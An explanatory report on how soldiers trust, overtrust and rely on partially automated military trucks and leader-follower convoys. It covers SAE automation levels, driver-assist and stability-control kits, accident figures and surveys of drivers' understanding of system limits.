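# Trust and Overtrust in Partial Automation of Military Ground Vehicles

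## Military driving, levels of automation and the meaning of trust

Partial automation of a military ground vehicle means that a computer steers and sets the speed while a soldier watches the road and stays ready to take over. Supply convoys are an obvious use. The second truck in a convoy can follow the first by itself, and the soldier in the driver's seat needs to steer or brake only if something goes wrong.

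A driver supervising a partially automated truck can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the truck brakes hard for a bush on the first morning, and she decides to drive it herself. The system would have coped for the rest of the day, but now she is busy driving when she could have been watching for an ambush. Or suppose the truck drives perfectly for a week, and she stops checking it. Dust then hides the truck ahead, and when she next looks up, she is leaving the road. The usual explanation is that she trusted the system too little in the first case and too much in the second. How far trust explains what drivers do is a harder question, and the answer depends on what "trust" means.

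### Driving while watching for an attack

A military driver has to reach a destination without crashing, as a civilian driver does, while also watching for attackers. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, a paper from a US Army programme on robotic vehicles, use the term "secure mobility" for crossing the ground as the mission demands while staying aware of what is nearby. They expect these two tasks to interfere with each other because both draw on the same limited supply of attention. As evidence, they cite a crew study in which an operator who drove and scanned the surroundings had a higher mental workload than one who only commanded the vehicle. Because the two operators differed in both driving and scanning, this comparison can't show how much of the extra workload came from scanning.

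Convoys also last a long time. *Motorized Convoy Operations*, a U.S. Marine Corps handout for new warrant officers, says that missions in Iraq and Afghanistan often covered hundreds of miles and easily ran past 24 hours without a break. It treats every convoy as a combat operation in which each Marine aboard has a duty ("There are no idle passengers on a convoy!"), and it lists overtired drivers among the dangers a commander must plan for. An army therefore has good reason to want a computer to do some of this driving.

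For an army, much of the benefit of automation comes from letting drivers look away from the road, behaviour that civilian researchers tend to treat as a warning sign. Alban and colleagues expect automation to let soldiers pay more attention to their surroundings or perform other duties. But a partially automated truck still needs someone to watch the road, so a soldier who uses the system as her commander hopes may look, to an observer, very much like one who has stopped supervising it.

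The roads differ too. In GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*, Bernard Theisen, who led ground vehicle robotics at the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, compared his convoys with commercial "platoons", groups of trucks that drive close together to save fuel. Nearly all the commercial trucks keep to highways already mapped to the centimetre, with phone coverage and good satellite positioning. Theisen had to assume "no comms, no prior data, and no infrastructure". A bridge on the map may have been destroyed overnight, and the Army may be jamming its own satellite signals. But Alberto Lacaze, whose company Robotic Research supplied the Army's automation, said in the same article that most military convoys carry supplies to bases in areas with some infrastructure, rather than running through war-torn country. So a soldier may well have weeks of good experience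 with the automation on decent roads before she reaches one it can't handle.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving on civilian roads, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when a trip can't safely continue. Stopping makes sense on a highway but may be the worst option in an ambush. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches convoy commanders to expect an enemy who wants to halt or delay them, and to plan around keeping the convoy moving. Under the drill in *Ambush*, an undated US Army course text, drivers caught in the kill zone (the stretch of road under attack) must drive out as fast as they can, and the vehicles behind push any blocking wreck off the road. In such an attack, braking for an obstacle and waiting for instructions could be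 fatal, so whether an automated truck deserves trust depends on the tactical situation as well as on the quality of its sensors.

### Where these systems sit on the SAE scale

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the driving. At Level 0 the human does all of it, though the vehicle may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed for a sustained period, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a set distance from the car ahead. At Level 2, called partial automation, the system controls both while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating limits (the roads, speeds, weather and terrain that suit it), and the human may stop watching but must respond when it requests a takeover. At Level 4 the human no longer has to respond,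 but the system still has operating limits. At Level 5 those limits no longer apply, at least on any road that an ordinary driver could manage.

The step between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for the soldier in the second truck. A Level 3 system must issue a timely request for the driver to take over and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. It also monitors its operating limits and prevents use outside them. The definition of Level 2 includes none of these requirements. SAE International notes that a Level 2 system can neither recognise nor respond to some events, so the driver has to spot them herself. The truck may go wrong without an alarm, so she has to know its limits and notice when she is near one.

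The levels describe the role a design gives the human, which may differ from what the human actually does. A driver who has stopped looking at the road still counts as the driver, even though she is neglecting the job. This is reasonable for a classification, but it means a Level 2 label is no evidence that anyone is supervising.

SAE International uses "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1, but acknowledges that people commonly apply the phrase to features outside its levels of automation. This report uses the broader sense because it suits military trucks better. Driver assistance here means functions that warn the driver, or briefly brake, steer or stabilise the vehicle, while she continues to drive. SAE International leaves these functions out of Levels 1 to 5 because they never take over part of the driving for a sustained period. Army kits often put them in the same truck as more ambitious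 functions, so one soldier may have to judge several systems at once.

Leader-follower convoys, in which a soldier drives the first truck and the others follow it automatically, are harder to classify. If a soldier in a following truck has to watch the road and be ready to take over, that truck is partially automated and Level 2 describes it well enough. If the following truck is empty, nobody aboard can take over, so it is beyond partial automation. Theisen told GPS World that a human-driven leader usually had three unmanned trucks behind it. He called the system "semi-autonomous" because the human in front still chose the route and judged the situation.

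The SAE scale doesn't quite fit a follower truck with no one aboard. The truck resembles Level 4 if it can always bring itself to a safe stop without help, but is closer to Level 3 with a remote standby driver if it sometimes needs a person elsewhere to step in. Either way, it follows a path set by a human, so it falls short of full autonomy, in which no human needs to watch or take over at any point in the mission. The scale also covers publicly accessible roads, so it applies to a desert track only by analogy.

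Under SAE's rules, a system that its makers intend for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during testing, even if a safety driver sits behind the wheel. The official level hardly matters for the safety driver's psychology, because she does the work of a Level 2 driver. We can therefore learn something about partial automation from what she does.

When the followers are empty, the trust that matters is mainly that of the crew leading them. That crew can't take the wheel of a follower, so its trust, or lack of it, will show in other decisions, such as whether to link the followers up at all, how fast to lead them and how often to look back. Getting these decisions wrong can be dangerous. Lacaze wanted each follower to stay within one tyre width of the leader's tracks, partly because those tracks may be the only strip of road that engineers have cleared of mines.

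### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust that most researchers on automated vehicles use. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust depends on the goal, and a soldier has several. A truck may be good at staying on the road and bad at getting her out of an ambush. Trust also requires uncertainty, because otherwise she would know what the truck will do, and vulnerability, because otherwise she would lose nothing by being wrong.

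Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as switching the system on, leaving it on and taking her eyes off the road. Lee and See link trust to reliance with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They place trust at the attitude stage. They acknowledge that the most widely accepted definition at the time, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a *willingness* to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. But they object that if trust already includes the intention to rely, it gets mixed up with everything else that affects that intention, such as how busy the operator is and how confident she is in her own driving.

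A soldier's trust in a system often doesn't match her use of it. She may trust the system and leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. She may also rely on it without trusting it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a paper on spacecraft by US Air Force and NASA researchers among others, notes that operators under very heavy workload tend to rely on an automated aid even if they don't trust it. A driver who is also scanning rooftops fits that description. She may also be under orders to keep the system on, in which case her reliance isn't evidence that she trusts it.

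Measuring trust raises the same problem. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a civilian overview, points out that trust cannot be observed directly, but reliance can. Inferring trust from reliance can be misleading. In the civilian simulator experiment reported in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), drivers in a Level 2 group kept their hands higher on the wheel than drivers in a Level 3 group. The researchers took this as a sign of lower trust, although the two groups' questionnaire ratings did not differ reliably. But the experimenters had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, so their hand position may have reflected obedience rather than lower trust.

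### Which kinds of reliance are errors

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit from them. Both errors can occur in the same line of work. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

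Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for a failure by designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. The operator's job then consists of whatever the machine does not do. Watching the tailgate of the truck ahead for ten hours in case something goes wrong might be an example.

Misuse and disuse both depend on whether the system can handle the situation and whether the driver relies on it, which gives four combinations.

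| | Driver relies on the system | Driver does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **System able to cope** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse (error) |
| **System unable to cope** | Misuse (error) | Appropriate manual driving |

Only two of the four cells are errors. Whether a soldier is right to switch the system off or leave it on depends on the row, which can change within seconds, so neither choice alone shows stubbornness or complacency. On the sandy Army test course that Alban and colleagues describe, soldiers in a moving vehicle controlled a small unmanned vehicle as it drove past barrels and traffic cones. The robot's laser sensor could detect the barrels, but the cones were too short. Taking over for every barrel would have been disuse, and leaving the robot to deal with the cones would have been misuse.

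The table simplifies real driving. Lee and See themselves warn that reliance comes in degrees, which matters a lot with partial automation because leaving the system on while watching the road is quite different from leaving it on and looking elsewhere. A soldier who looks away while the system is driving safely falls in the top left cell, but only by luck, since she would have looked away even if it hadn't been. The table also assumes that someone knows what the system can do, which the driver often learns too late. And the two errors are rarely equally harmful. If disuse means a tiring day and misuse means a truck in a ravine, a driver who is unsure has good reason to keep her hands on the wheel.

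Overtrust is the attitude that goes with misuse. Lee and See define it as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and they call trust that falls short distrust. Distinguishing the attitude from the behaviour is useful here too, because an exhausted soldier can misuse a system she has never trusted, and a soldier can overtrust a system she hasn't yet had a chance to switch on.

Calibration is the match between trust and the system's ability. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes by a fair amount when the system's ability changes. A driver's trust has poor resolution if it barely drops when the truck goes from clear air into thick dust. Trust has good *specificity* if it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the truck as a whole. Specificity was needed on the course with the barrels and cones, where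 no single score for "trust in the robot" would have been correct.

It follows that more trust is not always better. Walker and colleagues criticise some researchers for still trying to maximise trust, whatever the technology. They also concede that people usually judge calibration rather than measure it, which seems right, because a questionnaire score and a measure of how well a truck's sensors work in dust have no common unit. Their most useful point for convoys is that experience should be counted by the range of situations a driver has met with the system, not by hours or kilometres, so a soldier who has used it for a month on the same good supply road would still be a beginner.

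## What the driver-assist and leader-follower kits do, and where they stop working

A driver can judge how much to trust a truck only if she knows what its equipment does. Some kits only sound a buzzer, while others steer an unoccupied truck behind a leader. They also fail for different reasons. Dust can block a camera's view without affecting antilock brakes, and an enemy can jam satellite signals without affecting radar.

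### The accidents behind the demand

The US Army and Marine Corps want driver assistance largely because they lose so many people in ordinary accidents. *Military Vehicles* (2021), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counted 3,753 non-combat accidents with tactical vehicles (the trucks, Humvees and armoured vehicles that troops use in the field) in fiscal years 2010 to 2019. These accidents killed 123 service members. The two most serious classes, which cover deaths, permanent disabilities, three or more people in hospital, or at least $500,000 of damage, made up 342 of the accidents. Officials thought units reported serious accidents fairly accurately but left out many minor ones.

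Vehicles rolled over in almost a quarter of the accidents, but in 63 per cent of those that killed a service member. Rollovers fell from 131 in 2010 to 64 in 2019. Humvees, the light utility vehicles used by both services, had more accidents than any other type. But Army Strykers, the Marines' Light Armored Vehicles and the heavy mine-resistant trucks had more accidents per vehicle in service.

Later counts are lower, but they measure different things. Army Times' *Soldiers really need to wear seat belts year end analysis shows* (2020) reported 11 on-duty Army vehicle deaths in fiscal 2020, when collisions and rollovers reached a five-year low. Army Times also reported that nine soldiers died in on-duty ground accidents of all kinds in fiscal 2021. McDowell (2024), in *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers*, reports that accidental deaths of all kinds across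 the US forces fell from 407 in 2012 to 265 in 2022. Driver assistance probably explains little of the lower counts. The pandemic interrupted training in 2020, and the Army didn't start adding stability control to its older Humvees until 2021.

GAO found that the services blamed accidents on people far more often than on weather or machinery. It also read 51 detailed summaries of the Army's worst accidents, 28 of which mentioned complacency or overconfidence. So drivers were becoming complacent long before their vehicles had much automation. All 28 summaries also mentioned poor supervision, inexperience or bad planning, so it is hard to attribute those accidents to the driver's attitude alone.

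Of the Army's serious accidents, 58 per cent happened on a road or in a parking lot or other facility, and 68 per cent happened in daylight. This supports the case for driver assistance, because sensors from the car industry work best on proper roads in good light, but it doesn't show how many of the accidents a kit would have prevented. Human error is also an argument for better training, as Walt Yates, a former Marine Corps manager of training systems, argues in Air Force Times' *Tactical vehicle mishaps are training failures simulators could help* (2025). By his figures, a licensing course includes about 250 miles of driving, only 45 of them off road.

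### Warnings

The simplest kits only warn the driver, who still does all the steering and braking. *Army Eyes Driver Assist Systems* (Selinger, 2016) describes a driver-assist kit that the truck maker Oshkosh Defense unveiled in October 2015 in three versions, or "tiers". Tier one used a camera to warn drivers who were about to hit a vehicle or pedestrian, going too fast or drifting out of their lane. A typical collision warning divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the truck is approaching it, and sounds an alarm when the result drops below a set limit. At 40 metres and 10 metres per second, the driver has four seconds before impact.

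Mud on the lens or dust in the air can disable a camera, and an ordinary camera gets little light when a convoy drives without headlights. Theisen told Selinger that a lane warning also needs painted lines, which military routes often lack.

Theisen was also the technical manager of a more ambitious kit, the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System (AMAS), which Lockheed Martin later developed. "Appliqué" means that mechanics could add it to trucks the Army already owned. Theisen (2011), in *Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System (AMAS) JCTD*, divides the system into two parts. A by-wire kit, different for each model of truck, would let a computer operate the steering, brakes and throttle. An autonomy kit, much the same on every truck, would supply that computer along with cameras, radar, satellite positioning, radios and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

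Under the plan's minimum standards, the warnings could give no more than one false alarm per 1,000 miles and miss no more than 5 per cent of real dangers. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare real dangers are. Suppose a driver comes close to a collision once every 10,000 miles. Over that distance, a kit that only just met the standard would give ten false alarms and at most one true one, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A driver who waited for the alarm before braking would get no warning in one emergency out of twenty. For lane departure, the minimum standard applied only to paved roads, and unpaved roads were a longer-term objective.

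### Antilock brakes and stability control

An antilock system has a speed sensor on each wheel. If one wheel slows down much faster than the whole truck could, it is about to lock and skid, so the computer releases that brake and reapplies it many times a second. The driver can still steer while keeping her foot on the brake. Stability control adds a sensor for the angle of the steering wheel and a gyroscope that measures how fast the vehicle is turning. When the rate of turn doesn't match the steering, because the truck is sliding wide or starting to spin, the computer brakes individual wheels to correct its path.

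Dust and darkness don't affect either system, because neither uses cameras, painted lines or satellites. But both depend on the tires' grip. On ice, there may be too little grip for any pattern of braking to hold the truck on a bend. On deep gravel or fresh snow, antilock brakes can even lengthen the stop, because they keep the wheels from locking and digging in.

Stability control also can't repeal the physics of rolling over. To a first approximation, a vehicle on a flat bend tips when

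speed² ÷ radius of the bend > gravity × track width ÷ (2 × height of the centre of gravity)

If its tyres grip, a vehicle with 1.8 metres between its left and right wheels and a centre of gravity 1 metre up tips at about 76 km/h on a bend with a radius of 50 metres. With the centre of gravity at 1.3 metres, it tips at about 66 km/h. These figures are illustrative, and a real vehicle tips at a lower speed because its body leans on the suspension. McDowell, whose son died when his Light Armored Vehicle rolled over, notes that armies often added armour and heavier guns to Humvees during a war, which changed their balance. A driver who learned to corner in a lighter Humvee would be going too fast in the armoured one. Stability control can brake for her, but it can't help much if the edge of the road collapses under the wheels.

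The Army came late to this technology. In 2016 Bryan McVeigh, one of its project managers, told Selinger that cars had used rollover software for a decade, while the Army had it on only one type of vehicle, the MaxxPro armoured truck. *Army hits milestone* (Tricomo, 2024) reports that new Humvees have had antilock brakes and stability control since 2018. Older Humvees began to be retrofitted in 2021, after DSIAC's *Humvees Retrofitted With New Safety Upgrades* had described a pilot with ten National Guard vehicles. Army Technology reports that the kit, supplied by Ricardo Defense, also includes traction control, rollover protection and better brake parts.

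Workers installed the 10,000th retrofit kit in December 2023. McDowell puts the number of Humvees in 2017 at about 95,000, so this was roughly a tenth of the fleet, not counting new vehicles that already had the equipment. In August 2023 the Army raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may order, to more than 53,000 kits. The change was worth $385.6 million, with work due to end by 15 March 2026, according to Thropp (2023), *Ricardo Defense awarded 386m Army contract modification for Humvee safety tech retrofit*. U.S. Army's *Red River takes on HMMVW brake system* quotes a logistics director as saying that the plan was to retrofit the entire fleet "over time". Humvees from before 2019 are due to stay in service through 2040, according to DBusiness' *Detroit's Ricardo Defense Receives $20M Contract for Retrofit Kits from U.S. Army*.

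For years, then, soldiers will have moved between Humvees that correct a skid and Humvees that don't. The two feel the same to drive until one starts to skid. A driver who has come to rely on the system without knowing it was there could be in danger when she switches to a Humvee that lacks it.

Stability control reacts once a vehicle has begun to slide. An Army cold-regions laboratory has tried to give drivers earlier information using thumb-sized cameras that film the ground and the tyres. In tests on New Hampshire snow in early 2016, engineers in the passenger seats watched the video to tell whether the tyres were slipping. Selinger reports that the work was then at a very early stage.

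### Automatic braking and gap control

Oshkosh's tier two combined stability control with a forward-looking radar that could slow the truck if a crash was imminent. Radar measures an object's distance and speed of approach, and it works much better than a camera in dust and darkness. The computer compares the time left before impact with the time needed to stop, and brakes if the driver hasn't. The driver still steers and is responsible for ordinary braking. Tier three combined the first two tiers.

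AMAS used cameras, lidar and radar. In December 2015, soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland drove four M915 tractor trucks fitted with the kit, which slowed or stopped the trucks to avoid vehicles and other objects. Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Tim Schulteis, called the demonstration a success and said the soldiers liked it.

Emergency braking is harder to automate on a dirt track. A hole reflects nothing back to a radar, and an obstacle may be too low for the sensor, like the traffic cones on the Army's robot course. A bush or tall grass may reflect laser pulses much as a wall would and make the truck brake needlessly. A driver who has to push a wreck aside in an ambush also needs a quick way to override the brakes. Theisen's minimum standard for emergency braking in AMAS allowed one operator intervention per hour, and the goal was none.

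Adaptive cruise control uses the same radar continuously. The driver sets a speed, and the computer adjusts the throttle and brakes to keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead. A common rule for the gap is

desired gap = fixed distance + time headway × speed

The fixed distance keeps the trucks apart when they stop, and the time headway makes the gap grow with speed. If a commander wants a fixed distance of 10 metres and a headway of 2 seconds, the desired gap at 55 mph (24.6 metres per second) is 10 + 2 × 24.6, or about 59 metres. At 3 mph it is about 13 metres. If the radar measures 50 metres at the higher speed, the truck is 9 metres too close, so the computer eases off the throttle or brakes gently until the gap is right again.

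This rule works if the truck ahead slows down in the usual way. If both trucks brake equally hard and the follower starts half a second late, the 59-metre gap shrinks by only about 12 metres. But a truck that hits a mine or a wreck may stop almost instantly. On gravel, a loaded truck that can slow by 3 metres per second every second needs about 100 metres to stop from 55 mph, so it would hit the truck in front at considerable speed. A larger headway would prevent this but make the convoy much longer.

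Small errors can also grow along a long convoy. Suppose the leader slows by 5 mph and each following truck overreacts, slowing by a fifth more than the truck ahead. The second truck slows by 6 mph, the third by 7.2, and the eighth by nearly 18. Engineers call a convoy "string stable" if disturbances shrink as they pass back through it. *Delivery of Healthcare Resources Using Autonomous Ground Vehicle Convoy Systems* (Cheung, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2021) includes string stability among its proposed measures of convoy performance, along with the distance between trucks and the error in that distance. A soldier who tested the system in the second truck could overestimate how well it works in the eighth.

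Cheung and colleagues expect computers to hold shorter gaps than human drivers can, and cite estimates that closer driving cuts fuel use by 8 to 12 per cent. But they identify roadside bombs as the greatest threat to convoy crews, and one bomb can more easily damage two trucks when they are close together, so a commander may well give up the fuel savings to keep the trucks farther apart.

### Lane keeping and the step to partial automation

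For lane keeping, a camera finds the painted lines, a computer works out how far the truck is from the middle of the lane, and a motor turns the steering to bring the truck back. At Aberdeen, AMAS steered trucks that were straying from their lanes and blocked a lane change when another vehicle was in the blind spot. The driver was still driving, so this counts as driver assistance. If the computer steers continuously and also controls the gap to the vehicle ahead, the truck is partially automated, and the driver's job changes from driving to supervising.

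Without lane lines, the computer needs another way to find the road. Selinger describes two additions to military systems: lidar, which builds a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, and extra processing that gets a very precise position from satellite signals. Lidar can pick out a bank or a ditch, but a flat gravel plain may have no edge to detect. A precise position is useful only with an accurate map or a recorded route, and jamming can block the satellite signals.

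By-wire hardware can break too. In December 2015 the Army gave Oshkosh a contract for the basic design of a kit that would keep a supply truck driving safely after a part failed, without the driver having to step in. This demanding standard covers only broken parts, not the mistakes that working parts can make, such as a camera taking a tyre rut for a lane line.

The AMAS plan uses its own three levels, which differ from SAE's. AMAS Level 1 was mostly warnings, Level 2 was "automated driving" and Level 3 was convoy behaviour such as leader-follower. Theisen wrote that at Level 2 the operator could "focus on other convoy mission tasks while the vehicle safely operates itself", whereas at SAE Level 2 the operator has to keep watching the road. Two soldiers who both say they are driving at Level 2 could therefore have quite different ideas of what they should be looking at.

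### Following a leader

In a leader-follower convoy, the first truck sets the route, so the computers in the trucks behind it never have to choose one. Cheung and colleagues explain that the vehicles typically share their speed, intended manoeuvres or sensor data by radio. A follower can also track the truck ahead with its own cameras and lidar. It has to record the leader's path and drive along it, because steering straight at the leader's tailgate would make it cut the inside of every bend.

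NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), slides from a defence industry conference, includes the Army's targets for a leader-follower system. One soldier-driven truck would lead three to seven unmanned followers. The convoy commander could set a gap of 10 to 150 metres at speeds of 3 to 55 mph. Followers would avoid fixed and moving obstacles and then restore the gap. An operator could take over, and the system would work without GPS. Some of these targets are much tougher than those for AMAS four years earlier.

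| Target | AMAS minimum (2011) | AMAS goal (2011) | Leader-follower (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | over 40 km/h | over 80 km/h | 55 mph (89 km/h) |
| Sideways error from the leader's path | 100 cm | 50 cm | 9 inches (23 cm) |
| Vehicles in the group | 4 | 20 | 4 to 8 |

Trucks may not meet these requirements. In 2016 Lockheed Martin was still trying to make its followers trail the leader in a straighter line. The range of gaps also includes some that are alarmingly short at high speed. At 55 mph a truck covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a soldier aboard the follower would have no realistic chance of taking over if its brakes failed to respond.

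Dust and jamming are worst in combination, because having several ways to track the leader helps only if the same conditions don't defeat them all. If the enemy jammed GPS, AMAS was meant to fall back on matching the scenery or on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed, direction and time. Dead reckoning drifts, and a steady error of one degree in direction puts a truck about 17 metres off course after a kilometre, too far to stay in the leader's tracks. In clear air the follower can correct this by measuring where the truck ahead is, but on a dry dirt road that truck throws up dust that hides it.

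A follower that loses contact with the leader is meant to come to a safe, controlled stop. The NDIA slides give an example with nine cargo trucks, six of them unmanned. A bomb damages the first follower in one group. The second follower loses the signal, stops quickly and waits for orders. The vehicles ahead drive clear of the danger, while those behind halt and their gun trucks form a defensive perimeter. Once the area is secure, the commander reprograms the undamaged follower to join another group, and soldiers attach the wreck to a truck that can tow it.

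The advantage in this example is that nobody was aboard the truck the bomb hit. Leaving the six followers uncrewed also frees 12 people, at two per truck, which is enough to crew four gun trucks of three people each. But a working truck also sits still near the site of the attack until someone tells it what to do, when a human driver might have driven out.

The slides limit the system to combat areas, away from civilian traffic. A commander could break this operating limit without noticing if a convoy ran late and met morning traffic outside a town.

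Another target is an average of at least 15,000 miles between failures that abort the system. If this applies to each truck, a four-truck convoy on a 300-mile trip covers 1,200 truck-miles and should have about one such failure every twelve trips. That is rare enough for a crew to get used to smooth runs. The target doesn't cover how often a follower will drift off its path while its equipment appears to be working.

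Cost limits the choice of sensors, because an army may have thousands of trucks to equip. *Convoy Active Safety Technology* (Simon and Theisen, 2024), a paper from a 2012 symposium, describes an earlier attempt to build a convoy-following system with cheap sensors.

### Combat vehicles and uncrewed Humvees

With the hatches shut, the driver of a tank or infantry fighting vehicle looks out through periscopes, or through cameras and a screen, and has a worse view than a truck driver. Thermal cameras work in the dark, and a driver who uses a screen can sit deeper inside the armour, but relying on cameras also makes her a weaker backup for the automation. A truck driver whose lane-keeping camera is covered in mud can usually still see through the windscreen. If the driver of an armoured vehicle depends on the same camera as the computer, mud on the lens blocks the view for both just when she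 needs to take over.

Armies would also like smaller crews. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations* describes a 2025 US Army request to industry under the Crew Optimization and Augmentation Technologies programme. The Army asked about helmet displays, voice assistants and software that picks out threats across several colour and thermal cameras while the vehicle is moving. To make up for missing crew members, it wanted software that would divide tasks among the remaining crew and control stations that could switch between jobs.

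An army might give the job of driving to software, but if the automation is only partial, someone still has to watch the road. Removing the driver then leaves that task to a commander or gunner who is already busy looking for the enemy. An army saves a crew member only if the vehicle can drive for a while with nobody watching, which requires at least SAE Level 3. The request listed what the Army hoped to find, but it doesn't show that anyone could supply it.

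Several companies are now selling vehicles that need no driver aboard. Forterra showed its AutoDrive self-driving system on Hypercraft's Razorback vehicle at the Association of the United States Army's exhibition in October 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*). AM General, which builds the Humvee, had already announced that it would reuse the chassis for an uncrewed vehicle (Hill, 2026, *Humvee chassis to be used for new UGV line*). It displayed a proposed low-cost version at the exhibition, set up as a drone carrier (Cazalet, 2026, *AUSA 2026*).

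If the Army buys it, one unit could have three kinds of Humvee that might look much the same from a distance: an old one whose driver has to correct a skid, a retrofitted one that corrects skids automatically, and one with no driver.

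## Why assistance is said to be easier to understand than full autonomy

A soldier who moved between those three kinds of Humvee would probably find the driverless one hardest to understand. Its computer has to do everything she does when she drives, and she can't see how it does it, whereas stability control does only one small job. If that is right, an army should start with driver assistance and add automation gradually, as soldiers get used to the simpler systems.

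US Army officials have sometimes described the technology this way. McVeigh told Selinger that driver assistance was "a key technology to making leader/follower work". The U.S. Army's *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* describes a demonstration near Detroit where Theisen compared some of the trucks' on-road abilities to those of high-end luxury cars, which makes them sound familiar. But McVeigh seems to have been talking about engineering, and sharing a radar doesn't make two systems equally easy to understand. Oshkosh's engineers worked in the opposite direction, drawing on the company's unmanned TerraMax vehicle for their driver-assist kit. So the order in which engineers build these systems is a poor guide to which ones soldiers will understand.

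### What makes assistance look simple

Each assistance function does one thing that the driver already knows how to do. A driver who has braked for obstacles for years needs little explanation of a truck that brakes when it is about to hit something. A fully autonomous truck also has to choose a route, give way to other traffic and decide whether to stop for a plastic bag.

A driver using assistance sees cause and effect together. When the truck ahead slows, her own truck slows, and after a few repetitions she has a fair idea of the rule. If a fully autonomous truck makes an unexpected turn, the reason could be a blocked road, a new order or a fault, and all three may look the same from the cab.

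The driver can compare the truck's driving with her own, so she notices if it brakes later than she would have. If she dislikes what it is doing, she can press a pedal or turn the wheel, so she doesn't need to understand the system perfectly as long as she spots the problem in time.

These arguments are good, but they mostly concern what a system does. A driver supervising partial automation also has to predict when it will fail, which takes a different kind of knowledge.

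### Knowing what a system does and knowing when it will fail

In psychology, a "mental model" is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict its behaviour. The picture can be crude and still work. A driver who thinks of cruise control as "a foot on the accelerator that watches the truck in front" is wrong about the electronics, but she will predict what it does correctly most of the time.

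A driver's mental model of a system can describe its normal behaviour perfectly and still be useless at its limits. To predict a failure, the driver has to know what the system depends on, such as painted lines or a clear lens, and notice when it is missing. This matters more at SAE Level 2 than with a function that helps only occasionally, because the driver is already driving when that function steps in.

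Familiarity helps a driver understand the system's normal behaviour but can mislead her about its limits. "Keeping in lane" is a familiar task, so she is likely to assume that the truck does it the way she does, by looking at the whole road. Seeing cause and effect has a similar weakness, because she learns only from what happens in front of her. If the radar misses stationary wrecks, she can't learn this from watching the truck until it encounters one.

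Some civilian evidence supports this. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then used it on a set route ten times over two months. The drivers' mental models lost the limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. With practice, their models fit that route better but became less reliable elsewhere.

Drivers can judge a partially automated system by comparing it with their own driving when they can see what makes the road difficult. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan cars with partial automation. After watching a video of a clear road, between 24 and 34 per cent of each brand's owners thought they would steer better than the system. For a video of a pickup truck swerving with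 a trailer in the next lane, the range was 33 to 45 per cent. The owners were sensibly more cautious about an obvious danger, although the Tesla owners hardly changed their minds. But low sun or worn paint can make a camera fail on a road that looks easy to a human, and then the comparison falsely reassures the driver.

A driver can override the system without understanding how it works, which is a great advantage. But she must first realise that something is wrong, and afterwards she must know which parts of the system are still working.

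### What drivers know about the limits

The best recent evidence comes from civilian drivers. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,466 people in the United States who had recently driven a car with adaptive cruise control or some form of steering support. Respondents were tested on 28 true-or-false statements about what adaptive cruise control and lane centring do and where they stop working. One false statement was that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent.

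The 2,267 respondents who had bought their cars within five years got about 65 per cent of the cruise control items right and 67 per cent of the lane centring items. Guessing would have given them about 50 per cent, and a driver who knew 30 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 65 per cent. Yet 79 per cent of these buyers agreed they could trust adaptive cruise control.

The scores combine functions and limits, so they can't show which of the two the drivers found harder. A pair of 2021 surveys by DeGuzman and Donmez, which Mason and colleagues summarise, comes closer to separating them. Owners of cars with adaptive cruise control scored 52 per cent on knowledge of the system overall, against 47 per cent for people who had never driven with it. Both groups knew similarly little about its limitations, so owners had apparently not learned these from having the system.

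Interviews also support this. Salehi (2025) found that most participants' early mental models of partial automation matched the real systems, but that their understanding of the limits of Tesla's Autopilot in city driving was concerning.

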